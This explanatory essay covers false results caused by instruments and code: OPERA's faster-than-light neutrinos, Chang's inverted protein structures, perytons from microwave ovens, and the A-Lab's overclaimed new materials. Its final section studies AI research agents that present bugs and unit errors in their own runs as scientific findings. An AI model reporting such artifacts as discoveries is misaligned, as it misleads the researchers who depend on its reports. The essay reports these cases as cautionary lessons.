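Langmuir's talk includes a false effect that passed a blind test. Fred Allison, a physicist in Alabama, claimed that he could identify substances in very weak solutions from tiny delays in how they affected polarized light, and he reported several new elements. By Langmuir's account, colleagues gave him twenty or thirty solutions with coded labels, and he identified every one. The chemist Wendell Latimer learned the method from Allison and used it to report a heavy form of hydrogen, but he could never make it work again and did not know why. Langmuir, repeating these stories years later, had no explanation either. Perhaps something gave the labels away. A single success with coded samples could not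 establish an effect that even a trained and willing user could not find again.

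## Three historical errors in the instrument or the code

A research agent doesn't make observations by eye, but it does rely on clocks, cables and programs that somebody else set up. Faults in such equipment caused the errors in this section. A badly connected optical fiber made neutrinos seem faster than light, a short program turned protein structures into their mirror images, and microwave ovens produced radio signals that looked as if they had crossed space. The equipment all appeared to work, so nobody had an obvious reason to check it.

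### OPERA: neutrinos that seemed faster than light

OPERA was a detector in the underground Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy. It recorded neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unhindered, from a beam that CERN produced 730 kilometers away. The team had built it to test whether neutrinos change type on the way, but they could also use it to time the journey. In September 2011, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reported that the neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have.

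Light would need about 2,439,281 nanoseconds to cover the distance, so the neutrinos seemed to travel 25 parts per million faster than light. The statistical uncertainty was 6.9 nanoseconds and the systematic uncertainty was 7.4. Combined in quadrature, they give about 10.1 nanoseconds, which puts the result at six sigma. Physicists still had strong reasons to doubt it. Neutrinos from a supernova in 1987 had matched the speed of light to within two parts in a billion, although they carried far less energy than CERN's.

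CERN made the neutrinos by firing protons at a graphite target in bursts of 10.5 microseconds, more than a hundred times longer than the effect. Nobody could tell which proton had led to which neutrino. The team therefore recorded how the intensity of each burst rose and fell, added up these profiles for the 16,111 neutrinos they had detected, and shifted the total in time until it best fitted the arrival times.

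The measurement required the clocks at the two ends to agree to within a few nanoseconds. GPS receivers and atomic clocks synchronized the two surface sites, and the Swiss and German metrology institutes calibrated and checked the link. Surveyors measured the distance to within 20 centimeters, which light crosses in less than a nanosecond. Because the detector lay deep under a mountain, a pulse of light carried the time every millisecond from the GPS receiver on the surface down 8.3 kilometers of optical fiber to a master clock, which passed it on to the detector. The analysis corrected for the delay along this route, which the team had measured in 2006 as 40,996 nanoseconds, give or take 1, and had confirmed in 2007 with a portable atomic clock.

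The figure was wrong by the time OPERA took the data. At the lower end of the fiber, a device converted the light into a voltage, and the master clock registered the pulse once the voltage passed a threshold. The physicist Matt Strassler explains on his blog (Strassler (2012), in *OPERA*) that the fiber was not screwed all the way in, so less light entered the device, the voltage rose more slowly, and the clock registered the pulse late. The true delay was about 41,069 nanoseconds, so the master clock ran 73 nanoseconds behind the surface and gave every neutrino a time that was too early by the same amount.

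The master clock also ran slightly fast, by 124 nanoseconds per second. It kept its own time in cycles of 0.6 seconds, after which the next pulse reset it. For a neutrino that arrived *t* seconds into a cycle, the two faults together gave

error in the recorded time = −73 + 124*t* nanoseconds

The faults almost exactly cancelled at the end of a cycle, but CERN's neutrinos tended to arrive near the beginning. A neutrino that arrived a tenth of a second into the cycle would have seemed about 61 nanoseconds early.

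### How the fault escaped the checks

The OPERA team used a blind analysis, which means fixing the method before the analyst can see the result. They deliberately used outdated calibrations from 2006 and left out some known delays, so that the neutrinos appeared to arrive a meaningless 1,048.5 nanoseconds early. They waited until they had finished calibrating to apply corrections of 987.8 nanoseconds, which left 60.7 nanoseconds. Blinding keeps analysts' hopes from influencing the analysis and might have prevented Blondlot's error with N-rays, but it does not remove a timing offset caused by a cable.

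They had also compared subsets of the data. Results for neutrinos detected by day and by night differed by 17.1 ± 15.5 nanoseconds, which is consistent with no difference, and comparisons between seasons, years and energies showed no significant difference either. These comparisons could not have revealed the fiber's bad connection, because the connector had been in the same position since August 2008, before any of the data were taken.

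In October and November 2011, the team repeated the measurement using CERN pulses only 3 nanoseconds long, so that they could match each neutrino to its pulse without statistical fitting. Twenty neutrinos again arrived early. CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* (2012) described the result at the time as ruling out one possible source of error, and called for independent measurements. That description was fair, because the repeat changed the beam and removed the fitting but used the same fiber.

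Strassler points out that the team was also unlucky. In the repeat, the neutrinos arrived even closer to the start of the clock's cycle than before, so both runs had errors of similar size. If the original neutrinos had been spread evenly over the cycle, the drift would have cancelled about half of the effect. The two runs would then have given different results, and everyone would have known by November that something was wrong.

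Until then, the team had mostly rechecked the data analysis and the relativity calculations. In early December they measured the fiber delay for the first time since 2007 and found it 73 nanoseconds too long. On December 13 they screwed the connector in properly, and the delay returned to its old value.

This established that the fault existed in December, but not that it existed when the neutrinos arrived. A photograph taken in October for another purpose showed the connector already out of place, which cast doubt on the repeat but not on the original data. To check earlier dates, the team needed a clock that did not depend on the fiber. LVD, a neutrino detector about 160 meters away in the same laboratory, had one.

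*Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up* (Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues, 2012) compared the two clocks using muons, particles that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere. In one direction the mountain is thin enough for a few muons to come in almost horizontally and cross OPERA, then LVD. As long as both clocks are steady, the difference between the recorded times should stay the same. This comparison involved neither CERN's neutrinos nor the distance to CERN. The researchers had originally looked for such coincidences to study large cosmic-ray showers. They found 306 usable muons in about 1,200 days of data, which showed that OPERA's timing had shifted by 73 ± 9 nanoseconds in August 2008 and shifted back in December 2011.

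ICARUS, another detector at Gran Sasso, had meanwhile timed neutrinos from the same short pulses. In *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*, Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012) found that the neutrinos arrived when light would have, within the uncertainty. In the table, the first uncertainty is statistical and the second, if given, is systematic.

| Measurement | Neutrino events | Nanoseconds ahead of light |
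|---|---|---|
| OPERA, long bursts, as announced | 16,111 | 60.7 ± 6.9 ± 7.4 |
| ICARUS, short pulses | 7 | 0.3 ± 4.9 ± 9.0 |
| OPERA, long bursts, corrected | 15,223 | 6.5 ± 7.4 ± about 8 |
| OPERA, short pulses, corrected | 20 | −1.9 ± 3.7 |

Seven events were enough for ICARUS because the pulses were so short that the team could time each neutrino individually. The experiment used the GPS link and distance survey that OPERA had set up, so it was not a fully independent repeat. This made the comparison more informative, because if the link or the survey had been at fault, ICARUS should have seen early neutrinos too. Suspicion therefore fell on the equipment that the two experiments did not share.

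The theorists Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow had argued that neutrinos travelling faster than light would lose energy by emitting electron-positron pairs. The ICARUS team had also looked for these pairs and found none, which limited any excess speed to about a thousandth of the excess OPERA had reported.

Adam and colleagues published the corrected OPERA figures in a later version of their paper. In June 2012, CERN announced that four experiments at Gran Sasso had measured neutrino speeds consistent with the speed of light.

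### Whether to announce an anomaly

The September paper called the early arrival an anomaly and said that the team would keep looking for unknown systematic effects. It ended by saying that they "deliberately do not attempt any theoretical or phenomenological interpretation". In the terms used here, the team reported an anomaly and left others to decide whether it would become a finding. Newspapers did not wait for that decision. Nautilus' *The Data That Threatened to Break Physics* recalls a Guardian headline, "Faster than light particles found, claim scientists".

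Antonio Ereditato, who led the team, told Nautilus that a large majority had voted to go public and that rumors had already spread by then. *Timing glitches dog neutrino claim* (Reich, 2012) reports that Dario Autiero, who presented the result, said the team had spent six months checking it. Others thought this was not enough. Strassler asked why the team had not calibrated the timing equipment every year, or at least once more before the announcement, and why they had not compared muons with LVD earlier.

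In March 2012 the collaboration's institutions voted 16 to 13 for no confidence in its leaders. The vote fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to remove them, but Ereditato and Autiero resigned. The editorial *No shame* (2012) called the handling of the result a model of appropriate behavior, and CERN's research director praised the team's scientific integrity.

*Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down* (Reich, 2012) reports Ereditato's defense that scientists should release an uncomfortable result for scrutiny and then look for an instrumental effect that might explain it. This defense has some merit, because the announcement led to the short-pulse beam, which made the ICARUS measurement possible. But outside scrutiny had little chance of finding the fault. Strassler notes that outsiders could suggest mistakes in the statistics or the relativity but could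 not have known about a connector. The team found the fault within days of measuring the delay again. The critics therefore had a stronger case against the timing of the announcement than they would have had against its wording.

### Geoffrey Chang's inverted proteins

In 2001, the structural biologist Geoffrey Chang and his group at the Scripps Research Institute published in *Science* the structure of MsbA, a protein that carries substances across cell membranes. Several related structures followed. In December 2006, Chang, Roth and colleagues withdrew the work in *Retraction*. A data-processing program that the laboratory had inherited had swapped two columns of numbers, so the published structures were inside out, like a left glove mistaken for a right one.

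To find a protein's structure, crystallographers send X-rays through a crystal of it and measure the brightness of thousands of spots, which come in pairs. If all the atoms scattered X-rays in the ordinary way, the two spots in a pair would be equally bright, and a structure and its mirror image would give the same pattern. Researchers tell the two apart by adding heavy atoms, which make one spot in a pair slightly brighter than the other. If the spots in one pair measure 103 and 100, the difference is +3. A program that swaps the two columns of measurements changes this to −3 and reverses the sign for all the other pairs too.

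The results looked coherent because the swapped data were exactly what a mirror-image protein would have produced. The distances between atoms were right, the calculations converged, and the model fitted the data it came from. The group also processed the data from its later crystals with the same program, so each new structure seemed to support the earlier ones.

The error would have been obvious in a sharp image, because the building blocks of natural proteins are left-handed and the helices they form twist to the right. But these crystals gave blurred images. Even the corrected MsbA structure that Chang's group published in 2007, RCSB PDB's *Crystal Structure of MsbA from Salmonella typhimurium with AMPPNP, higher resolution form*, has a resolution of 3.7 angstroms, more than twice the distance between neighboring atoms in the chain. A helix looks like a plain rod in such an image, so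 the group could fit ordinary right-handed helices into the rods without noticing that the rods were arranged the wrong way round.

An early warning came when the first detailed structures from this family of proteins did not agree. The Scientist's *A tale of two transporters* describes the puzzlement this caused. Kaspar Locher of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology told the magazine that the MsbA structure was a surprise, though he also called it an impressive achievement. The disagreement proved little at the time, since related proteins can differ. Then, in September 2006, Locher's group published a higher-resolution structure of a closer relative of MsbA, and its parts were arranged quite differently. Chang checked his own processing to find out why and discovered the swapped columns.

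By then several hundred publications had cited the 2001 paper. Gawrylewski, in *Retractions unsettle structural bio*, reports that another researcher, Higgins, said the structures had caused a great deal of confusion over five years. Chang blamed ten lines of code, and said he used to trust the program's output as he would a social security number. Sources differ on how many papers were retracted. Buntz (2025), in *Software broke scientific reproducibility*, gives five, while a blog post, *A Sign, a Flipped Structure, and a Scientific Flameout of Epic Proportions* (2007), lists six.

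Buntz suggests that AI assistants with access to a laboratory's code and logs could soon make such retractions seem outdated. Buntz's examples of errors they could catch are dropped rows, mismatched units and sample labels that point to two different records. An assistant looking for those would probably have missed the error in Chang's program, because no rows were missing and both columns held plausible numbers in the right units. Running the program on a crystal of known handedness would have been a better test.

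### Perytons: radio signals from the kitchen

In 2007 astronomers reported a radio burst lasting a few thousandths of a second in old data from the Parkes telescope in Australia. Its high frequencies had arrived before its low ones, as happens when radio waves travel through the thin ionized gas between the stars, which slows low frequencies more. The delay is proportional to 1/frequency² and grows with the amount of gas along the way, which astronomers express as the dispersion measure. This burst's dispersion measure was 375, too high for the gas in our own galaxy to explain, so the source seemed to lie far outside it. The event, FRB 010724, became known as the first fast radio burst.

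Astronomers searching the archive for more bursts then found signals with a similar sweep from high to low frequencies that evidently came from Earth. They called them perytons. Petroff, Keane and colleagues (2015) report in *Identifying the source of perytons at the Parkes radio telescope* that many perytons had dispersion measures of around 400, within about 10 percent of the value for FRB 010724. This similarity led other astronomers in 2011 to question whether the burst had come from space.

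The Parkes receiver has 13 beams, each pointing at a slightly different patch of sky. A distant source shows up in one beam or a few neighboring ones, but perytons showed up in all 13, as a nearby source would because the telescope cannot focus on it. They also occurred during office hours and mostly on weekdays. *Perytons and their Possible Sources* (2014) adds that four of five detections at Parkes fell in June or July, the Australian midwinter. The timing pointed to human activity, but weather was still a possible cause. *Fast Radio Bursts* (2018), a review, lists electrical discharges in the atmosphere, meteors and passing aircraft among the explanations that astronomers considered. *What Perytons Aren't, and Might Be* (2014) lists microwave ovens as a speculative possibility, along with others such as fluorescent lamps, power supplies and circuit breakers.

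In December 2014 the observatory installed a monitor that scanned for interference over a much wider range of frequencies than the telescope observed. Three perytons appeared in one week the following January. Each time, the monitor picked up strong emission at 2.3 to 2.5 gigahertz, the range that microwave ovens use, while the telescope recorded the peryton at about 1.4 gigahertz. The source had to be at Parkes, because an identical monitor 400 kilometers away picked up similar emission on only one of the three occasions, probably by coincidence, and a telescope in India observing the same part of the sky during one of the events detected nothing.

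The emission at 2.4 gigahertz could not fully explain the perytons, because the monitor recorded several hundred such spikes over the following weeks and hardly any came with a peryton. Petroff and colleagues began by heating mugs of water in the site's ovens. On February 27 they got one peryton, but later learned that somebody had been using another oven, in the staff kitchen, at the same time. On March 12 they pointed the telescope in directions where perytons had been common and got none. On March 17 they stopped the ovens by opening the door instead of waiting for the timer. The staff kitchen oven produced three bright perytons exactly when the door opened, with dispersion measures of 410.3, 410.3 and 399.6. An oven in the visitors' center produced six more, with values between about 190 and 260. This explained why the known perytons fell into two groups, around 200 and around 400.

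Some details remain unexplained. Opening the door produced a peryton only about half the time, and the researchers could not say why an oven's magnetron, the part that generates the microwaves, emits a sweeping signal as it shuts down. More than a third of the 46 known perytons at Parkes occurred within seven minutes in June 1998, many of them 22 seconds apart. That interval matches the kitchen oven's on-off cycle at reduced power, but nobody knows how the radiation escaped with the door closed. The researchers wondered whether a piece of aluminum foil caught in the door had let it out.

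With the source known, they could test whether an oven had also produced FRB 010724.

| | Perytons at Parkes | FRB 010724 |
|---|---|---|
| Beams with a strong signal | All 13 | 3 |
| Local time | Mostly office hours, with a peak around lunch | 5:50 a.m. |
| Dispersion measure | Around 200 or 400, depending on the oven | 375 |
| View from the oven to the receiver | Usually clear | Blocked by the dish for the kitchen oven; clear for the visitors' center, where the dispersion measure does not fit |

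The burst's dispersion measure suggested that it came from the kitchen oven, but the dish stood between that oven and the receiver, and the visitors' center, another possible source, was closed. Other fast radio bursts arrived at all hours and, unlike perytons, followed the 1/frequency² law precisely.

### The cost of dismissing an anomaly

Fast radio bursts turned out to be real. The 2018 review describes a source, FRB 121102, whose repeated bursts allowed astronomers to trace it to another galaxy. For several years, though, a sensible person could have attributed all fast radio bursts to interference, because FRB 010724 closely resembled the perytons and most strange signals at a radio telescope come from Earth.

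Rejecting every surprising result would be the wrong lesson to draw from OPERA and Chang. Suppose one anomaly in a hundred is a new phenomenon. A rule that rejects all anomalies will be right 99 percent of the time and will never discover anything. Its mistakes are also hard to notice, because journals retract false findings but nobody keeps a list of discoveries rejected by mistake. An agent that has learned to distrust every odd result could therefore do very well on tests with planted false results and still be useless for finding new phenomena.

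Ereditato made a similar argument when he told Nautilus that scientists who accept only reasonable results will never make an unexpected discovery. He also said that "the worst data are better than the best theory", which goes too far, since his own data were less reliable than the theory of relativity. Physicists were right to think that OPERA was probably wrong, but they still needed to measure again because they could not tell from their doubts alone which part had failed.

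Filters for known interference can also reject real signals, though fewer of them. Rejecting every signal with a dispersion measure near 400 would have removed the first fast radio burst along with the perytons. Rejecting signals that appear in all 13 beams is much safer, because it depends on where a signal comes from rather than how odd it looks. Petroff and colleagues proposed using emission at 2.4 gigahertz as another sign of a peryton, but they warned that a real burst could coincide with such emission by chance, especially during the day. An automatic system that treated this sign as decisive would reject some real bursts that arrived while a microwave oven was in use.

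A better understanding of perytons eventually removed the suspicion that FRB 010724 was an artifact. Petroff and colleagues searched old surveys, found 21 more perytons, and used the recorded times and telescope directions to work out which oven could have caused them. They could do this only because the observatory had kept data full of signals that most astronomers regarded as rubbish.

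## The robot laboratory that reported 41 new materials

The A-Lab is a robot laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, built by a team led by Yan Zeng and Gerbrand Ceder. Its software also interpreted most of the measurements, which people had done in the historical cases, even when the fault lay in a cable or a program. The software's interpretations became the main result of a *Nature* paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023), which reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, a success rate of 71 percent.

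Critics soon argued that none of the compounds was new, and *Nature* corrected the article in January 2026. The corrected version, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), claims 36 of 57 compounds and no longer has "novel" in its title.

### From prediction to verdict

The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystal structures. The team selected compounds that were predicted to be stable or nearly stable and had no experimental counterpart listed in the database. They removed compositions that appeared in a handbook or in a collection of recipes from some 24,000 papers, as well as compounds that would react with air. They kept 58 whose ingredients were readily available.

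For each target, a program trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients by analogy with similar materials, and another program proposed a temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and scanned it with X-rays for eight minutes. A neural network identified the substances present, and a fitting program estimated how much of each there was. If the target seemed to make up more than half of the sample, the software stopped working on it. Otherwise it tried another recipe. The system ran 355 recipes, about 21 a day, and classified 130 of them as having produced their targets.

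### Reading a diffraction pattern

A crystal contains regularly spaced layers of atoms. X-rays reflect weakly from each layer, and at most angles the reflections cancel one another. They reinforce one another when

λ = 2*d* sin θ

where λ is the wavelength, *d* is the distance between layers and θ is the angle at which the X-rays strike them. The grains of a powder point in every direction, so an instrument that sweeps through the angles records a series of peaks, which is called a diffraction pattern. The positions of the peaks reveal the spacings, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where. A mixture gives the patterns of all its ingredients on top of one another.

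To identify a substance, researchers compare the measured pattern with one calculated from a proposed structure. In a procedure called Rietveld refinement, they adjust details such as the spacing and the share of each ingredient until the two curves are as close as possible. The usual score for the mismatch is

*R* = √[Σ *w*(measured − calculated)² / Σ *w*(measured)²]

where the sums run over all the angles and the weights *w* give noisier points less influence. The A-Lab's fitting program had learned by trial and error to reduce the mismatch.

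A low score shows that a structure fits the data, but other structures may fit too. At the A-Lab, the most important alternatives differed from the targets only in how ordered their atoms were. When two metals share a set of positions in a crystal, they can alternate in a fixed arrangement, like the colors on a chessboard, or be arranged at random. Both versions have the same framework, so most of their peaks are in the same places. Ordering adds a few peaks or changes the heights of others, but these differences can be too small to see if the metals have similar numbers of electrons, because X-rays scatter from electrons.

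One of the A-Lab's targets, Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, was an ordered arrangement of tin, antimony, lead and oxygen. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony has 51, so X-ray diffraction barely distinguishes them. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) show in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that the target's calculated pattern is almost identical to that of a disordered compound from the 1980s. That compound is related to the pigment Naples yellow, and tin-containing versions date back to ancient Egypt. Leeman and colleagues remark that people have lost and rediscovered these versions ever since, most recently at the A-Lab.

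The prediction method made this confusion likely. Standard calculations need one whole atom at every position, so the Materials Project contains only ordered structures. If chemists know a compound only in its disordered form, its ordered version can look like an undiscovered material.

### A missing peak

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised objections on social media soon after the paper appeared. He then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others to re-examine all the compounds the A-Lab team had counted as made. They presented their critique in the paper by Leeman and colleagues.

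Mg₃NiO₄ illustrates their argument. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide both have the structure of table salt and can form a disordered mixed crystal in any proportion. The Materials Project predicted an ordered compound with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom and each metal in its own positions.

The ordered crystal should produce a peak that the disordered one lacks. The structure repeats every 4.2 angstroms (an angstrom is a ten-billionth of a meter), with another layer of atoms halfway between. X-rays with a wavelength of 1.54 angstroms reflect in step from layers 4.2 angstroms apart when sin θ = 1.54/(2 × 4.2), which gives a θ of about 10.6 degrees. Instruments report twice this angle, or 21.1 degrees. At this angle, reflections from the halfway layers are out of step with the others. They cancel completely if the metals are mixed at random, because all the layers are then alike.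 In an ordered crystal, neighboring layers contain different proportions of the metals, so the reflections cancel only partly and leave a peak. The measured pattern has no peak at 21.1 degrees.

The peaks that did appear indicate the composition. The repeat distance is 4.214 angstroms in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, and in mixed crystals it changes roughly in proportion to the nickel content. The A-Lab team's published structure has a distance of 4.203, which implies a nickel share of (4.214 − 4.203)/(4.214 − 4.172), or about 26 percent, compared with the 25 percent the formula requires. The sample therefore had the right metals in the right ratio, but in an arrangement chemists already knew.

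A rough calculation suggests that this was to be expected. Szymanski and colleagues report in their supplement that ordered Mg₃NiO₄ is only 11 millielectronvolts per atom lower in energy than its ingredients. The entropy of randomly mixing the metal atoms lowers the free energy by −*kT*(¼ ln ¼ + ¾ ln ¾) per metal atom, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the absolute temperature. At 1,000°C this is about 62 millielectronvolts, or 31 per atom when the oxygen is included. Unless mixing requires a lot of energy, the disordered crystal should be more stable at that temperature.

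Team members made Mg₃NiO₄ by regrinding and reheating the powder after the robots' attempt failed, so it was one of two successes counted in addition to the 41. People also took over the analysis whenever the automatic fit was poor. If they suspected disorder, they fitted a disordered version of the target and still counted the synthesis as a success. The published structure for Mg₃NiO₄ is disordered, so someone had presumably noticed the disorder, but the team does not seem to have asked whether the disordered version was already known.

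### Four kinds of error

Leeman and colleagues looked most closely at 36 samples that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, including the two that people had finished by hand. They found at least one of four errors in 35 of these samples, and three of the errors in some. Seven more of the claimed compounds, not counted in the 36, made up less than half of their samples.

| Error | Samples affected, out of 36 | Example |
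|---|---|---|
| The fit is too poor to support a conclusion | 18 | Ba₂ZrSnO₆, where the fit left several peaks unexplained |
| The structure in the fit is not the predicted one | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄ |
| Nothing shows that the metals are ordered, and a disordered version is known | 24 | Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ |
| The compound is the predicted one, but others had already reported it | 3 | MnAgO₂ |

Because 24 samples showed no evidence of ordering, the critics estimated that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds. In some cases the data could not have shown whether the sample was ordered. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the peak that would have shown ordering lies at 9.3 degrees, below the 10 degrees where the A-Lab's scans began.

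Leeman and colleagues accepted that the A-Lab had made three of its 58 targets, but other researchers had reported all three by the time the paper came out. They concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

That is slightly too harsh in the case of one compound, CaFe₂P₂O₉. The critics found nothing wrong with its fit. According to the A-Lab team's supplement, the only report published before the A-Lab paper was of a natural mineral, and it appeared after the team had submitted its manuscript, so the A-Lab has a fair claim to the compound if credit goes by date of submission. The synthesis was also a good example of what the software could do. The first recipes gave glassy samples with little of the target, but the program identified which intermediate products to avoid and reached a yield of 75 percent.

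The critics had to reconstruct the X-ray data from published graphs, and they did not claim that their own fits were final. Finding a known substance that explains a sample's pattern about as well is enough to show that the sample is not evidence of a new material, though proving what the sample contained would take more.

### Looking only for confirmation

Leeman and colleagues traced the individual errors to positive testing, the habit of looking only for evidence that agrees with a hypothesis. A chemist who heats the elements X, Y and Z to make XYZ might instead get a mixture of XY and YZ, some other known compound, or unreacted ingredients. A good match with XYZ is weak evidence until somebody has checked whether these alternatives match just as well. The main database of known inorganic crystals has about 200,000 entries, so there is usually an alternative to check.

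This criticism needs qualifying because the A-Lab's software could recognize known substances. The team had trained the neural network on the target and on known crystals that shared elements with it. For example, when the laboratory tried to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆, it kept producing the known compound LaMnO₃ and recorded a failure. The critics found no comparison with the most likely rival explanation, the disordered version of the target. The BICEP2 team similarly fitted gravitational waves but not dust in its analysis.

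The fitting program could not make up for this gap. Its training rewarded a close fit, and ordered structures are usually easier to fit closely because they are less symmetrical than disordered ones and so have more adjustable parameters. The overall score also doesn't reflect what each peak implies about the sample. If the peak at 21.1 degrees is small, its absence barely changes *R*, even though that absence rules out the ordered compound. A peak of the same size from a leftover ingredient might not matter.

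When an experiment appeared to fail, the software usually ran another, which could correct the verdict. It stopped after an apparent success, so it ran no further experiment that could expose a mistake.

### The reply and the correction

Ceder replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the compounds. Chemistry World (2024) quotes him as having "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement". He wrote that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve, not what people could do with its samples. This is a reasonable defense of the robots but not of the claim to 41 novel compounds, which depended on what the samples contained. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University who was not involved, told the magazine that the approach deserved high-level publication but that a knowledgeable person still had to analyze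 the data.

The correction came more than two years after the first objections, partly because of incentives. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report that they re-analyzed the X-ray diffraction patterns by hand and that reviewers assessed the new analysis. The team confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive, because X-ray diffraction alone could not establish that the target compounds were present. They removed one more compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because the training data had mistakenly included it. The success rate fell to 63 percent.

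In the re-analysis, the authors checked whether known substances could account for the peaks, as the critics had asked. They report that in all 36 cases they could get a satisfactory fit only by including the target. But people did this check afterwards, and it had no effect on the A-Lab's own decisions.

In the correction, the authors also write that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The 2023 text only partly supports this. It described the targets as absent from the training data, but it added that 52 of the 58 had no previous synthesis reports as far as the authors knew. It also described how they had checked the novelty of each candidate against experimental sources.

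The corrected supplement lists earlier reports of the same or a closely related composition for 44 of the 57 remaining targets. The team had originally claimed to have made 38 of these 44, including the two that people finished by hand, but only 4 of the 13 without such reports. Targets with familiar chemistry may be easier to make, but one would also expect this pattern if many of the successes were known compounds. A one-sentence summary published with the corrected article still credits the A-Lab with 41 novel compounds.

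### What the two sides still dispute

Leeman and colleagues accept that three of the compounds were made, while the authors now claim 36, or 38 including two finished by hand. Much of this gap comes from how the two sides treat disorder. The authors count a disordered version of the target as a success if it has the same crystal structure and overall composition, because the calculations behind the targets cannot represent disorder. Leeman and colleagues reject this because ordering can change how a material conducts electricity, responds to magnets or speeds up reactions. For Mg₃NiO₄, the two sides could agree on the sample's atomic structure and still disagree about whether the target was made. Leeman and colleagues list 16 samples that lacked evidence of ordering but did not have a very poor fit. For many of these, the dispute is mainly about what counts as the target.

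The authors and their critics also disagree about facts. The calculated X-ray pattern of CaNi(PO₃)₄ is almost identical to that of Ni₂(PO₃)₄, a known compound, so a good match cannot show that any calcium entered the crystal. Measuring the elements in individual grains might show whether it did. Leeman and colleagues want the composition of every new material measured, whereas the authors base their 36 successes on X-ray patterns. The authors also say the software generally identifies the main substance in a sample reliably, but the critics rejected half of the 36 fits they examined.

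The laboratory's researchers no longer claim that the compounds were new to science, but they have not said how many might be. The critics had said before the re-analysis that none were new.

### After the correction

The corrected article describes the team's results differently, but the loop is the same. The authors do say that future laboratories will need software that handles impurities better, along with other techniques such as electron microscopy.

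Newer software for reading diffraction patterns makes the missing comparison. *Dara* (2025) presents a program that searches all plausible combinations of substances for a given set of elements and tests the promising ones by refinement. If several combinations explain the pattern, the program returns all of them and leaves the choice to experts or further measurements. It cannot separate two structures that give the same pattern, but a user would at least know that both were possible. However, a laboratory that runs 21 experiments a day may produce ambiguous patterns faster than chemists can resolve them, and Leeman and colleagues warned that a robot laboratory waiting for human analysis may be no faster than an ordinary one.

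Another problem is that software may work well on its tests and then be used on samples unlike the ones it was tested on. The A-Lab team trained its fitting program on eight patterns from samples of a single compound, Li₂MnO₃, and checked it on three mixtures of two other substances, whose proportions it estimated accurately. The A-Lab then used the program on targets that together contained 33 elements, and many of these targets had much more complicated structures.

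*Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (Johnson and Abshire, 2026) studies a related problem in agents that operate X-ray microscopes. Johnson and Abshire both work for Zeiss, which makes the microscopes. They tried 105 configurations, which differed in the language model, the number of cooperating agents and the documents the agents could consult. The models were older ones, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. They recorded 1,949 runs across 53 tests, which ranged from moving a part of the microscope to completing a whole scan.

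They then trained a statistical model on these records to predict which runs would pass. They scored it by how often it ranked a randomly chosen pass above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.78 for new configurations on familiar tests, but 0.55 when they withheld whole tests from the training data. It had mostly learned which tests were hard, which did not help it predict results on new tests. A laboratory therefore could not use these results to choose the best agent for an unfamiliar task. Part of the reason may be that the model had no description of the new task, such as whether it involved image analysis, and Johnson and Abshire suggest adding one.

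The study does not show that the agents themselves failed at new tasks. Johnson and Abshire also gave the agents five tasks from outside the 53 tests, and in successful runs an agent centered a plastic block about 29 millimeters wide, measured it, scanned it and counted the large pores inside. The agent moved the block and calculated the magnification fairly reliably because it used fixed, calibrated tools. Finding the pores was the least reliable step, for which the agent wrote new image-analysis code each time. The researchers knew the block had five pores more than a millimeter across, so they could tell when the count was wrong. With an unfamiliar sample, researchers might have no other count to check the agent's against.

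## How AI agents report side effects of their own work as findings

An agent may report an effect as a fact about the world when something in its own run produced it, such as a bug or the way the agent defined a measure. This does more harm than an error like miscounting the pores in a plastic block, which nobody would mistake for a discovery. Human researchers can make the same error, as Chang's group did with its inverted proteins.

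When an agent reports a side effect of its own work as a finding, the error can look much like fabrication or overstatement in the finished paper. It differs from fabrication because the number is real, and from overstating a sound result because the number describes the agent's procedure instead of what it was studying.

### A broken program presented as biology

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tested tauFisher, a published method for telling the time of the body's internal clock from gene activity. The agent wrote its own version of the method and ran it on synthetic data made of smooth waves. The program gave the same answer, about 11.5 hours, for every sample and was within two hours of the correct time in 16.7 percent of cases. Any fixed answer would do as well, because a four-hour window covers 4/24 of the day.

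The agent's version of tauFisher returned the same value whatever the input and however much noise the data contained. The agent noticed the problem, as the word "collapse" appears 53 times in its log, but it concluded that tauFisher "exploits non-linear and non-sinusoidal features in biological expression data" and therefore fails on simple waves. A broken program is a much more likely explanation for constant output. The agent could have tested its version on real data that the original method handles well, where a failure would have suggested that the program was broken.

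Another agent simulated a lithium battery to find out whether its voltage reveals how much of the negative electrode has stopped working. It calculated that the loss would be detectable only at 122 percent, which is more than the whole electrode. The agent called this "a critical finding that contradicts the paper's optimistic claim", but the result came from a tenfold error in units. Correcting the error would lower the figure to about 12 percent.

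Some bugs invalidate one claim without affecting another. An agent comparing weather forecasts divided by the number of latitudes in its grid (121) instead of the number of longitudes (240), which inflated every forecast error by a factor of √(240/121), or about 1.41. The comparison between two forecasting systems was still valid because the bug affected both equally. But the agent also had to report the error for one of them, which came out as 37.9 meters instead of about 26.9.

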